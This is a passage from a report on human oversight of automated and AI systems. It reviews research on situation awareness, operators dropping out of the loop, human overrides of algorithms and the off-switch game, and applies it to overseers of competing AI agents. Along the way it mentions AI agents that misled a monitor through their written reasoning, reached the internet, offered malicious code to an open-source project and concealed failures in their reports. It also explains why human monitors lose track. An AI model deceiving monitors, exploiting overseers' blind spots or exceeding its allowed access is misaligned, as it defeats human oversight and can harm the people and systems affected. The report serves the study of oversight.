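Outside scrutiny of the three cases has been uneven. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days on OpenAI's premises examining its incident for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research. They reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Anthropic has agreed to an initial eight-week investigation by METR, with access to its records and staff. AISI said in August that it also intended to have METR review its case, but as of late October that review was still to come. Until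 it appears, the most detailed accounts of the July tests come from AISI, which ran them, and Anthropic, whose model was responsible for most of the attacks.

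## How people who monitor automation lose track of the situation

The OpenAI responders who let a hacking test continue on June 27 had much of the relevant information but misjudged where the agents' behavior would lead. Researchers studied similar failures long before AI agents existed, mostly among pilots, plant operators and drivers who monitor automatic equipment.

### Three levels of awareness

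The engineer Mica Endsley defines *situation awareness* as perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and foreseeing what comes next. An analyst watching an AI system defend a company's network might perceive that the administrator's account has copied a large file, understand that an intruder has stolen the password, and foresee that the intruder will delete the backups. An analyst who sees the copying but takes it for routine maintenance has perceived the event without understanding it.

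Endsley's method for measuring situation awareness is to freeze a simulation at a random moment, hide the displays and ask people questions, such as which account copied the file, who is using that account and which machine is in danger next. Researchers then compare the answers with the true state of the simulation. Asking people how aware they feel is less reliable, because someone who has missed an event doesn't know they missed it. The random timing stops people from preparing, although the questions may teach them what to watch for during the rest of the session.

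Some researchers instead infer awareness from how well people respond when the automation fails. That is easier to measure, but a poor response may also come from lack of practice.

### Why better automation can make stepping in harder

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that the more advanced an automatic system is, the more crucial its human operator may become. Engineers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who typically has to watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong. But a process that has gone wrong is unusually hard to control, so the operator needs more skill than average despite having had less practice than before the process was automated.

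An experienced plant operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while a novice makes it swing above and below the target. After a long period of only monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like a novice. They may also be unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault or from their own last correction. Knowledge also fades without use, and people acquire it only by using it. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would never have the chance to learn.

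Even a skilled operator needs to know what the process is doing now. People who ran plants by hand sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process and form predictions that would help them make decisions later. Someone who has to take over immediately has only the current readings.

Trying to watch more carefully doesn't solve this. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments which found that even highly motivated people can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy lasted 15.4 hours, about thirty times as long. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

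Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) mentions an airliner whose autopilot corrected for a failing engine until it no longer could, so the crew did not know anything was wrong. An automated network defender could have the same effect if it kept removing an intruder's tools without closing the way in, because the network would look normal to the analyst until the defender failed.

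The most difficult problem Bainbridge raises is how people can check machines that decide better than they do. If a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the person can't check each decision as the computer makes it and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why that judgement should be good enough to check it. Bainbridge called checking such a computer "an impossible task".

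One remedy is to make the computer decide at a speed and by methods that a person can follow, even if that is less efficient. Debate is one such remedy, but an automated attacker or defender doesn't have to work in a way its overseer can follow.

### From acting to watching

Researchers call people who monitor automation *out of the loop* when they have lost the awareness or skill needed to take over. In an early experiment that Endsley helped run, an expert system (a program that applies stored rules) automated a navigation task, and the researchers varied how much control people kept over the decisions. When the system failed, low awareness was associated with slower decisions, and people who had kept some control lost less awareness than those who had kept none.

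The researchers thought the most likely cause was the shift from acting to watching, though they also considered whether people had stopped paying attention, trusted the system too much, or received less feedback from it. Someone who plans a route has to compare the alternatives and will probably remember why they rejected the motorway, whereas someone who only checks a suggested route can approve it without thinking about the motorway. This would explain why looking at the right screen isn't enough, and it fits an older finding in psychology that people remember things better when they have produced them themselves.

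If acting keeps people aware, it matters which part of a task they keep. Kaber and Endsley divided control into four functions and defined ten levels of automation by who performs each one. Five of the levels show the range:

| Level | Monitors the situation | Proposes options | Chooses one | Carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
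| Decision support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Thirty students played a simulation in which colored boxes moved toward the center of a screen. They earned rewards for eliminating boxes and were penalized for those that reached the center. Nobody could eliminate every box, so the students needed a strategy. Each student completed four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation stopped three times, leaving the student to work by hand for a minute. In the other two, the researchers froze the simulation three times and asked questions.

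The students dealt with the most boxes when they made the plans and the computer helped to carry them out. They dealt with fewer when they and the computer devised strategies together, and Kaber and Endsley thought this joint work might have overloaded the students. The most boxes reached the center under full manual control.

But *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), apparently a longer account of the same experiment, found that people recovered less well from a failure if the automation had been carrying out the plan for them. Most overseers of AI agents are in this position. They may set the goal and even approve a plan, but the agents do everything else.

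### Eighteen experiments combined

Individual experiments of this sort are small and often disagree. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues discuss a 2014 meta-analysis that three of them helped write, covering 18 such experiments. Its main finding was that more automation improves results while it works but makes them worse when it fails. The researchers call this the *lumberjack effect*, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

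The meta-analysis measured this with Kendall's τ, a correlation between rankings. Take every pair of conditions in an experiment, and let *C* be the number of pairs in which the more automated condition did better and *D* the number in which it did worse. If there are no ties,

τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*).

τ is 1 if more automation always helped people recover and −1 if it always hurt. If people recovered best with medium automation, less well with low and worst with high, then more automation helped in one of the three pairs of levels (low to medium) and hurt in the other two, so τ = (1 − 2)/3 = −1/3.

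| Measure | Experiments | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Self-reported workload | 12 | −0.24 |

The trade-off looked much steeper in experiments where automation went from analyzing information to choosing an action. The average in those experiments was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. This is what one would expect if choosing actions keeps people aware of the situation, and an overseer of two competing AI agents usually makes none of those choices. But the −0.90 seems to come from only two of the six experiments, because the others did not measure manual performance after a failure.

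The meta-analysis also used a coarse method, because many of the original papers did not report effect sizes. It used only whether each difference was statistically significant, so an experiment with two levels of automation scored 1, 0 or −1, and a small difference could count as much as a large one.

The evidence on awareness is the least consistent. Awareness fell with more automation in five of the eleven experiments, was unaffected in four and rose in two. It tended to rise among the students with the colored boxes (τ = 0.60), perhaps because they were less busy. If they were more aware but still recovered less well after the automation had done the work for them, people must lose something besides awareness. They may understand the situation but be out of practice at dealing with it.

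Even a real trade-off doesn't mean that less automation is better. Let *q* be the probability of a failure during a session, *b* the benefit of extra automation when nothing fails, and *L* the additional loss when something does. Extra automation is worthwhile if

(1 − *q*)*b* > *qL*.

If a failure loses 200 times what a normal session gains, extra automation is worthwhile as long as fewer than about one session in 200 fails. An overseer may be right to automate everything and still be badly prepared when a failure happens.

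### The dispute over nuclear operators

Only three of the 18 experiments used experts, such as pilots and air traffic controllers. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the lumberjack effect with licensed nuclear operators in a full power plant simulator. The crews followed realistic procedures with varying amounts of help from a computer. Their awareness rose with more automation, and the expected effects on workload and on handling failures did not appear. Jamieson and Skraaning had already questioned in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* whether the existing data were suitable for designing complex workplaces.

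Wickens and colleagues objected that the automation in this experiment never failed. The computer guided the crews through tests of the plant's pressure-relief system and kept working when a valve did not close, so one would expect it to help. A proper test would have removed the computer's guidance without warning, or made it recommend a wrong step.

Wickens and colleagues also have a serious objection to the awareness measure, which was based on asking operators how important various readings were at a given moment. They think the questions partly tested general knowledge of the plant, which licensed operators have anyway. For example, an operator may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.

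The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare normal operation with failure. The operators' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them further out of the loop. With only eight crews in each condition, the experiment could also easily have missed a moderate effect. A comparison of eight crews, each working under both conditions, has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is at least about 1.2 times the standard deviation of each crew's difference between conditions.

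Jamieson and Skraaning, in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), answered all five criticisms and kept their skeptical conclusion. Wickens and colleagues agree that the question is open for complex work but reject the claim that their model has little to offer designers. The lumberjack effect is reasonably well supported for students doing simple tasks. The nuclear experiment doesn't refute it, because the automation kept working. But the meta-analysis doesn't establish that experts are affected as strongly.

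The nuclear experiment may be more useful as evidence that a reliable tool helps people notice problems elsewhere. Anthropic's live monitors are meant to be such a tool. When one correctly detects that an agent has reached the internet, the person it alerts is like an operator whose computer is working and whose valve is stuck. If the monitor misses the connection, the person is in the situation that worries Wickens and colleagues.

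### Drivers who have to take over

Automated cars create the out-of-the-loop problem for ordinary people. Some systems let drivers take their eyes off the road but require them to resume control when alerted. *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* (Soares, Lobo and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 36 simulator experiments on such takeovers. All of them reported *takeover time*, the time from the alert to the driver's first movement of the steering wheel or pedals. If there is no alert, takeover time is measured from when the danger becomes visible.

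Takeover time measures how quickly a driver begins to act, not whether the driver understands what is happening on the road. A driver who grabs the wheel after two seconds and swerves into an occupied lane would have a shorter takeover time than one who checks the mirror, finds a gap and begins steering after four seconds. Only nine of the 36 experiments reported how close in time the car came to a collision, and only eight reported how often drivers crashed. Most of the experiments therefore provide little evidence about how much longer drivers need to regain safe, steady control.

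Drivers took longer to respond when the first warning left them more time, which Soares and colleagues attribute to the lower pressure to act at once. A slow response after an early warning may be a good sign if the driver uses the extra seconds to look around, or a bad one if they use them to finish a game. To find out which happened, researchers would have to ask what the driver noticed or examine the driving that followed.

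Simple experiments may also make takeovers look easier than they are. Drivers took over faster and crashed less often in basic simulators and when they had nothing else to do. An earlier review that Soares and colleagues describe found shorter takeover times among people who had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. A participant's first takeover is probably closest to real life, where a driver may go for months without a request. *Driver Situation Awareness for Regaining Control from Conditionally Automated Vehicles* (2025), a review of 34 studies, lists 23 factors that influence awareness, from the traffic situation to the driver's other activities, so no single number of seconds is likely to give every driver enough time to take over.

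Ways of intervening in an AI-versus-AI process also differ in whether the overseer must understand the situation or only react to it. Stopping a test on an isolated network takes little understanding, because the agents can do no harm once they have stopped. To override a single decision, the overseer needs to know why it is wrong. To take over the defense of a live network, they need to know what the intruder controls, what the automated defender has already tried and what either might do next.

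Bainbridge made a similar distinction for industrial plants. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. A person can shut the process down by hand if it can safely run for several minutes while they work out what is happening. An aircraft in flight can't be shut down, so a person or an automatic system has to stabilize it. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of a failure would be unacceptable, they shouldn't build the process.

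### What carries over to AI agents

AI agents work with text, code and software tools, which gives their overseers some advantages over a pilot or driver. The agents leave a written record that an overseer who has lost track can read. The overseer can often pause the agents while reading, which a driver can't do with traffic. In a debate, the record may contain everything the judge needs.

In long runs, however, the record quickly becomes too long to read in practice. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. When two agents act against each other, the overseer also has to work out how each agent's actions affected the other's.

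In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply the older research to AI agents but report no new experiment. They point out that an agent's plans, reasoning, tool use and exchanges with other software are dense, appear rapidly and may be spread over several places. The person overseeing an agent often has to use it for their own work while also judging its safety. If the agent keeps asking for permission, that person may start approving requests without reading them.

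People can misunderstand what an agent did even when they have a complete record. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that an agent's written reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions, and that agents sometimes conceal failures in their reports. Claude Mythos 5's written reasoning misled the monitor that missed the PyPI attack. A person could have made the same mistake after reading every line, because they would have perceived all the events but misunderstood what they meant.

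Mitchell and colleagues describe research showing that experienced programmers take shortcuts when they oversee coding agents. They treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and they assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts save time and often work, but a programmer who relies on them doesn't know what the agent did between the plan and the tests. Some programmers become so distant from the code that they have trouble fixing simple problems.

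Mitchell and colleagues go further and claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that long use of AI wears away the skills people need to supervise it. The evidence for this is weaker. It includes people's own reports that supervising agents is dull, studies of reliance on chatbots, and an experiment that found reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays. Writing an essay with a chatbot is very different from supervising two agents on a network. Mitchell and colleagues report no experiment that paused an agent and asked the overseer what it was doing, so their evidence can't show how much awareness overseers lose or how quickly.

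They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions and people have to follow its plan as it unfolds, and that agents are changing faster than people can get used to them. Feedback may matter even more, because people can learn when to distrust a machine only if its mistakes come to light. Anthropic did not discover a January break-in until August, so nobody watching such runs could have learned from that mistake in the meantime.

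Poor oversight could also affect the agents, because models trained on human approval tend to exploit people's blind spots. Mitchell and colleagues warn that tired people may approve whatever summaries look confident and are easy to skim, which would teach the agents to write that way. They do not claim to have observed this.

### Staying aware without interfering

An obvious way to keep people involved is to give them part of the task from time to time. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined 35 studies of systems that shift work between people and machines as conditions change. Compared with fixed automation or manual control, these systems improved safety-related measures, such as awareness and recovery from failures, by about 0.30 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.55). With an improvement of that size, the average person using such a system would do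 better than about 62% of people without one. The figures are approximate and combine very different tasks, so they support a modest benefit at most.

With this method, people can also become confused about who is in control, or fail to step in because they expect the machine to adapt. Johnson found the smallest and least consistent benefits when the machine changed the division of work based on the person's performance.

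Taking regular turns at the task makes sense for an analyst who works alongside an automated network defender, as long as the analyst can defend the network competently for a few minutes. It makes much less sense in a debate or a red-teaming test, where taking a turn would make the overseer more aware of the situation but compromise the result.

Overseers might get some of the benefit without affecting the process by predicting the next move. Before each new stage of an attack, the overseer would write down what they expect the attacker to do, then compare this with what happens. Mitchell and colleagues recommend a similar practice for decisions, where people record their own view before they see the agent's. Making predictions keeps the overseer thinking actively, and several bad predictions in a row are a sign that they have lost track. The agents must not see the predictions, which could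 act as hints.

Practicing on recorded runs could help operators preserve their skills. Bainbridge recommended simulators for the same purpose but noted that nobody can simulate a fault they have never imagined. Operators should therefore practice general strategies for unfamiliar problems as well as fixed responses to known ones. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training because they get the least experience from real failures.

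Mitchell and colleagues also recommend dividing long tasks into shifts. If the figures from industrial plants carry over, with half-hour watches and fifteen minutes for each new person to catch up, a 15.4-hour attack would need 31 watches and about 23 hours of staff time. It would take less staff time to have an automatic monitor do the routine watching and give a person time to catch up when it raises an alarm, with the agents paused if possible.

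An organization can also test whether its overseers are still paying attention by planting known errors for them to find. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving people a break or more training if they miss too many. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a machine's failures, because operators would stop trusting it. Planting an error in an AI-versus-AI process could also change how the agents behave. The organization could avoid both problems by altering only the overseer's display, telling overseers in advance that it does this, and revealing each planted error before any response to it takes effect.

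A few planted errors would give only a rough estimate of how often one overseer misses them. If an overseer misses three out of ten, the estimated miss rate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. The organization would need results from many sessions to tell whether an overseer was tired or just unlucky, and would have to make the planted errors resemble the failures it is worried about.

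## When human overrides improve or worsen a machine's decisions

An overseer who fully understands the situation can still overrule a machine that was right. Overriding a machine improves the result only if the person judges better than the machine in the cases where they disagree. Researchers have tested this with shop buyers, judges and others who worked with a single machine, but apparently not with people who oversee two AI systems acting against each other.

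### People with AI against the better of the two

The broadest evidence comes from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* They combined 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In over 95% of the human-AI systems, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision.

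To put different tasks on one scale, the researchers used Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

*g* = (average score of people with AI − average score of the better of the two alone) / standard deviation,

with a small correction for experiments that had few participants. A negative value means that the combination did worse than one of its members would have done alone.

| Type of comparison | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
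|---|---|---|
| All 370 comparisons | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Person stronger than AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI stronger than person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). But overriding a machine usually means choosing between set options, and the combination showed a loss in tasks of that kind. The gain in creative tasks may be due to chance, since only 34 comparisons involved them.

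Whether the human or the AI was better at the task mattered more than the type of task. In one experiment, an AI identified birds in photographs correctly 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and people with the AI's advice 90%. When the task was detecting fake hotel reviews, with the same set-up, the AI was again right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with advice 69%. People with advice would have scored four points higher if they had never overruled the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to distrust the machine.

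The averages probably overstate the loss a little, because the higher of two measured scores is partly due to luck. Also, someone who has to choose between a person and a machine beforehand can't count on picking the better one.

### Generative AI and the chance to learn

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the experiments from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no clear gain or loss, which might have meant that the problem was fading.

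Newer evidence doesn't support that. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyze 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced the loss to −0.20.

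Results tended to be better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, although the researchers made many such comparisons without correcting for multiple comparisons. They also checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. Because they accepted only peer-reviewed experiments, which take time to publish, their results may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026.

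People may also do badly because experiments rarely let them find out when the AI is wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 result. In a typical experiment, people made 30 decisions in one session, with no practice, and never learned the right answers. Only 10 of the papers included conditions that gave people the answers.

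With this feedback, the average *g* was 0.12, compared with −0.17 without it. The gap was wider when the AI explained its advice (0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). Explanations may help people who can check how reliable the AI is and mislead those who can't. But both positive averages could be due to chance, and no experiment varied only the feedback. If feedback does matter, people judging debates on questions with no answer key are at a disadvantage, because they can't get it.

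### Buyers who overruled a stock program

Professionals are more likely than participants in a short experiment to have information the machine lacks. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) worked with an American car parts retailer. A program forecast demand for each part in each store and recommended removing parts that sold poorly. The company's buyers, who decide what the stores stock, rejected more than half of these recommendations.

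In a year-long trial covering more than 30,000 products, the researchers had some stores follow the buyers' overrides while a random selection of other stores ignored them. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) reports that the stores that followed the overrides were 5.77% less profitable. The overrides raised profit by more than 23% for parts that were new to the market, but they lowered profit overall because most parts were not new.

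A new part has no sales history from which to forecast demand. While cars are under warranty, dealerships do the repairs and order parts directly from manufacturers, so the manufacturers know early which parts are selling. The buyers learned this by talking with their suppliers. Economists call this *private information*, which here means information the person has and the machine lacks.

### Judges who overruled a bail algorithm

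Private information helps only if people use it well. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. The judges could overrule it for any reason. They overruled it in 18% of cases, including over half of the cases where it recommended detention.

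A judge who releases fewer people than the algorithm recommends may simply be stricter, which doesn't make her worse at predicting. The researchers therefore compared each judge *j* with the algorithm at the same release rate:

Δ*ⱼ* = *Mⱼ* − *Aⱼ*.

Here *Mⱼ* is the share of judge *j*'s released defendants who then missed court or were arrested. *Aⱼ* is what that share would have been if the algorithm had released the same number of people, starting with the lowest scores. A positive Δ*ⱼ* means the judge's overrides made the decisions less accurate.

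Nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. To work around the missing outcomes, the researchers relied on the court's practice of assigning judges almost at random within each shift, which gave each judge a similar mix of defendants. They looked at how misconduct changed from stricter to more lenient judges and extended the pattern to a hypothetical judge who released everyone below a given score.

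On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by flipping a coin. The remaining 10%, roughly six judges, beat the algorithm.

Replacing judges with software can make decisions less accurate. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael 2024) reports a randomized trial of a bail tool in which cash bail decisions were less accurate when the tool's score or a language model replaced the judge. The tool's advice did not make judges' own decisions more accurate. The two studies looked at different decisions and measured accuracy differently, so both may be right. Many judges also seem to take little notice of such tools. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi 2026) reviewed the evidence and found at most modest effects on bail and sentencing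 decisions.

### What the better judges did differently

The judges who beat the algorithm overruled it about as often as the other judges did, and the defendants in those cases looked similar in the algorithm's data. A court therefore couldn't identify the better judges by counting their overrides. They also resembled the others in age, politics and experience, though they were less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

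To test whether private information explained the difference, Angelova and colleagues built a program that imitated the judges' decisions using only the data that the original algorithm had. The better judges outperformed their imitation, so their private information was helping them. The weaker judges did worse than theirs, so their private information, or the way they used it, was hurting their decisions.

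In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker ones gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to vivid events. After a case in which someone had been arrested for serious violence while on release, they detained more unrelated low-risk defendants, without any detectable fall in misconduct.

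An override is therefore most promising when the person can name a relevant fact that the machine doesn't have. A general feeling that something is wrong is a weaker reason, though some people's feelings are evidently better than others'. Letting only the good judges override would be useful, but even with tens of thousands of cases, the estimates for individual judges were too uncertain to identify the good ones reliably.

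### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple model to work out when a human veto adds value. A robot is considering an action worth *U* to a person, but is unsure what *U* is. It can act immediately, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the action and wait for the person to allow or stop it. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person.

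If the person always decides correctly, they allow the action when *U* is positive and stop it when *U* is negative. Waiting is then worth E[max(*U*, 0)], where E is the average over the possible values of *U*. This is at least max(E[*U*], 0), the best the robot can do without asking, and it is strictly more if *U* could be either positive or negative.

The result depends on the model's assumption, stated in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), that the person knows what the action is worth and the robot doesn't.

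Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then allow for human error. Their example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which obviously shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. If the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the gain from waiting is

Δ = *σ*² E[*π*′(*U*)] − |*μ*| Pr(*C*).

*π*(*U*) is the probability that the person allows an action worth *U*, and *π*′ is how steeply this probability rises as the action gets better. *C* is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot's uncertainty is high and the person's choices closely follow the real value. The second is the loss from overruling a guess at random. In the toddler's case, the car's uncertainty about what to do is fairly low and the toddler's choices have little to do with the quality of the driving, so the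 second term is larger.

A robot that is certain about *U* has no reason to wait for someone who makes mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly proves that a machine dealing with an imperfectly rational person will keep its off switch working only if it is uncertain what the person wants.

### How often an overseer can be wrong

Suppose an automated network defender wants to rebuild a server that may be infected. Rebuilding is worth 10 with probability 0.9. With probability 0.1 it wipes files that nobody has copied, which is worth −50. Leaving the server alone is worth 0. If the defender goes ahead unattended, the expected value is

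0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4.

Now give an operator a veto, and suppose the operator errs with probability *e*, whether the rebuild is good or bad. The expected value becomes

0.9 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.1 × 50 × *e* = 9 − 14*e*.

A perfect operator would raise the value from 4 to 9. The veto helps as long as *e* is below 5/14, or about 0.36, so an operator who is right two times out of three helps only slightly.

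If the files are irreplaceable and losing them is worth −500, an unattended defender is worth 9 − 50 = −41, and one whose operator has a veto is worth 9 − 59*e*, where *e* is the operator's error rate. The veto is better than running unattended if *e* is below about 0.85, so by that comparison even an operator who is usually wrong looks valuable. But the company could also forbid the defender to rebuild servers, which is worth 0, and the veto is better than that only if *e* is below about 0.15. With an operator who errs 30% of the time, the company would lose 8.7 on average for each proposed rebuild, so it should forbid rebuilds instead of relying on the veto.

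The two kinds of error are unlikely to be equally common. If an operator blocks a share *a* of the good rebuilds and allows a share *b* of the bad ones, the value is 9 − 9*a* − 5*b* with the smaller loss and 9 − 9*a* − 50*b* with the larger one. Compare a lenient operator, who blocks 2% of good rebuilds and allows 70% of bad ones, with a nervous operator, who catches every bad rebuild but also blocks 60% of the good ones:

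| Arrangement | Value if a bad rebuild costs 50 | Value if it costs 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Defender runs unattended | 4 | −41 |
| No rebuilds | 0 | 0 |
| Lenient operator has a veto | 5.3 | −26.2 |
| Nervous operator has a veto | 3.6 | 3.6 |

The lenient operator shows *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. This is fairly harmless when the possible loss is modest, and in those cases the nervous operator's overrides make things worse. Only the nervous operator helps when the possible loss is severe.

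Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In their formula,

*π*(*U*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*U*/*β*)),

a larger *β* means a more erratic person. With *β* = 20, the operator would block 38% of the good rebuilds and allow 8% of those that lose 50, which gives a value of 5.2. The same operator would practically never allow a loss of 500. That seems optimistic, because a disastrous action doesn't always look disastrous. The malicious code that an agent offered to an open-source project in July 2026 could only work if the maintainers took it for a routine change. Error rates may also drift upward over a long session as the operator loses track of the situation.

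The example also leaves out losses from delay. If each proposal loses 2 while the defender waits for an answer, the operator must err less than 21% of the time, rather than 36%, to improve on the unattended defender. If the loss from waiting is 5 or more, even a perfect operator doesn't improve on it.

Nor is it always free to say no. If an attacker is already on the server, leaving it alone might be worth −20. With the smaller loss, the value with a veto is then

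9 − 14*e* − 20 × (0.1 + 0.8*e*) = 7 − 30*e*,

where 0.1 + 0.8*e* is the probability that the operator blocks the rebuild. This exceeds 4 only if *e* is below 0.10. The same operator could be worth having on a quiet network and a liability during an attack.

### Counting the same evidence twice

So far we have assumed that the operator's mistakes are unrelated to the defender's, but the two often rely on the same evidence. Suppose an analyst and an AI both start out thinking an intrusion is 50% likely, and after reading the same log, each raises that to 80%. If the analyst then treats the AI's opinion as independent confirmation, the analyst will raise the odds from 4:1 to 16:1, or about 94%. The probability should stay at 80%, because both opinions are based on the same log.

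Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model what this mistake does to decisions. A person and an AI each estimate an unknown quantity. The *precision* of an estimate is 1 divided by its variance, so better information means higher precision. Let *τ*₀ be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, *τ_H* that of the person's own information and *τ_A* that of the AI's. The overlap *λ* is the share of the AI's information that the person already has. With *T* = *τ*₀ + *τ_H* + *τ_A*, the average squared errors are

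- person alone: 1/(*τ*₀ + *τ_H*)
- AI alone: 1/(*τ*₀ + *τ_A*)
- person who uses the AI but double-counts: 1/*T* + 2*λτ_A*/*T*².

The last term is the price of the overlap. It arises partly because shared information isn't new, and partly because the person gives it too much weight. AI alone does better than the person with AI when

*τ_A* > [*τ_H* − 2*λτ*₀ + √((*τ_H* − 2*λτ*₀)² + 8*λτ_H*(*τ*₀ + *τ_H*))] / (4*λ*).

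If *τ*₀ and *τ_H* are both 1 and half of the AI's information overlaps with the person's, the threshold is about 1.41:

| Precision of the AI | Error of person alone | Error of person with AI | Error of AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| 1.2 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.33 |

More overlap lowers the threshold. When overlap exceeds ½ + *τ_H*/(2(*τ*₀ + *τ_H*)), which is 0.75 with these numbers, the best choice is never the person with AI but whichever of the two is more precise alone. If more than half of the AI's information overlaps with the person's, a person with a weak AI can do worse than they would alone.

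In the last row of the table, the AI has all of the person's information and an equal amount of its own. The person can't add anything, so double counting can only make the decision worse. The formulas give the same result whenever the AI's information includes all of the person's. An overseer who has read only part of two agents' logs is in roughly this position if the agents have the full logs and the overseer has no other relevant information. A judge may make a similar mistake when two copies of one model agree in a debate, by counting their agreement as two opinions.

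A person who combined the information correctly would never do worse than the AI alone. Amin and colleagues therefore suggest training people to allow for overlap, and training AI to predict what people miss instead of what they already know. They conclude that AI alone will eventually outperform a person using it if the AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. But in their model the AI can't become more precise than its sources allow, so it might never reach the threshold in a job where it can't access much of the evidence. They did not measure the overlap in any real job, so it is hard to tell how close a particular system is to the threshold.

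### Choosing which overrides to allow

A company can accept some overrides and reject others. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments at Zalando, a European fashion retailer. An algorithm set the discounts, and managers could replace them with deeper ones. The managers knew about fashion trends that were missing from the algorithm's data, but they chose one discount for all countries, while the algorithm chose one for each country.

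Before the experiments, the researchers ranked the managers' overrides by their likely effect on profit margin, using the company's own forecasts. In the first experiment, they blocked a random selection of overrides from the bottom half of the ranking for 15 days. Profit on the affected products rose by 237%, a figure that is so large partly because some of them had been losing money at the managers' prices. The second experiment covered about 650,000 products and blocked overrides regardless of their rank. This had no significant effect on profit overall, but blocking the better-ranked half reduced it.

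So the company could tell to some extent, before the overrides took effect, which ones would be good. But each experiment lasted only about two weeks. In the second, blocking the overrides cut sales of the affected products by 39%, and clothes that don't sell may need a bigger discount later.

A filter of this kind would also have trouble ranking the car-parts buyers' best overrides, which were on new parts, because the program had no sales history for them. In such cases it makes more sense to divide the decisions between the buyers and the program beforehand. The retailer that Kesavan and Kushwaha studied could let buyers choose which products to stock and let the program distribute them among the stores.

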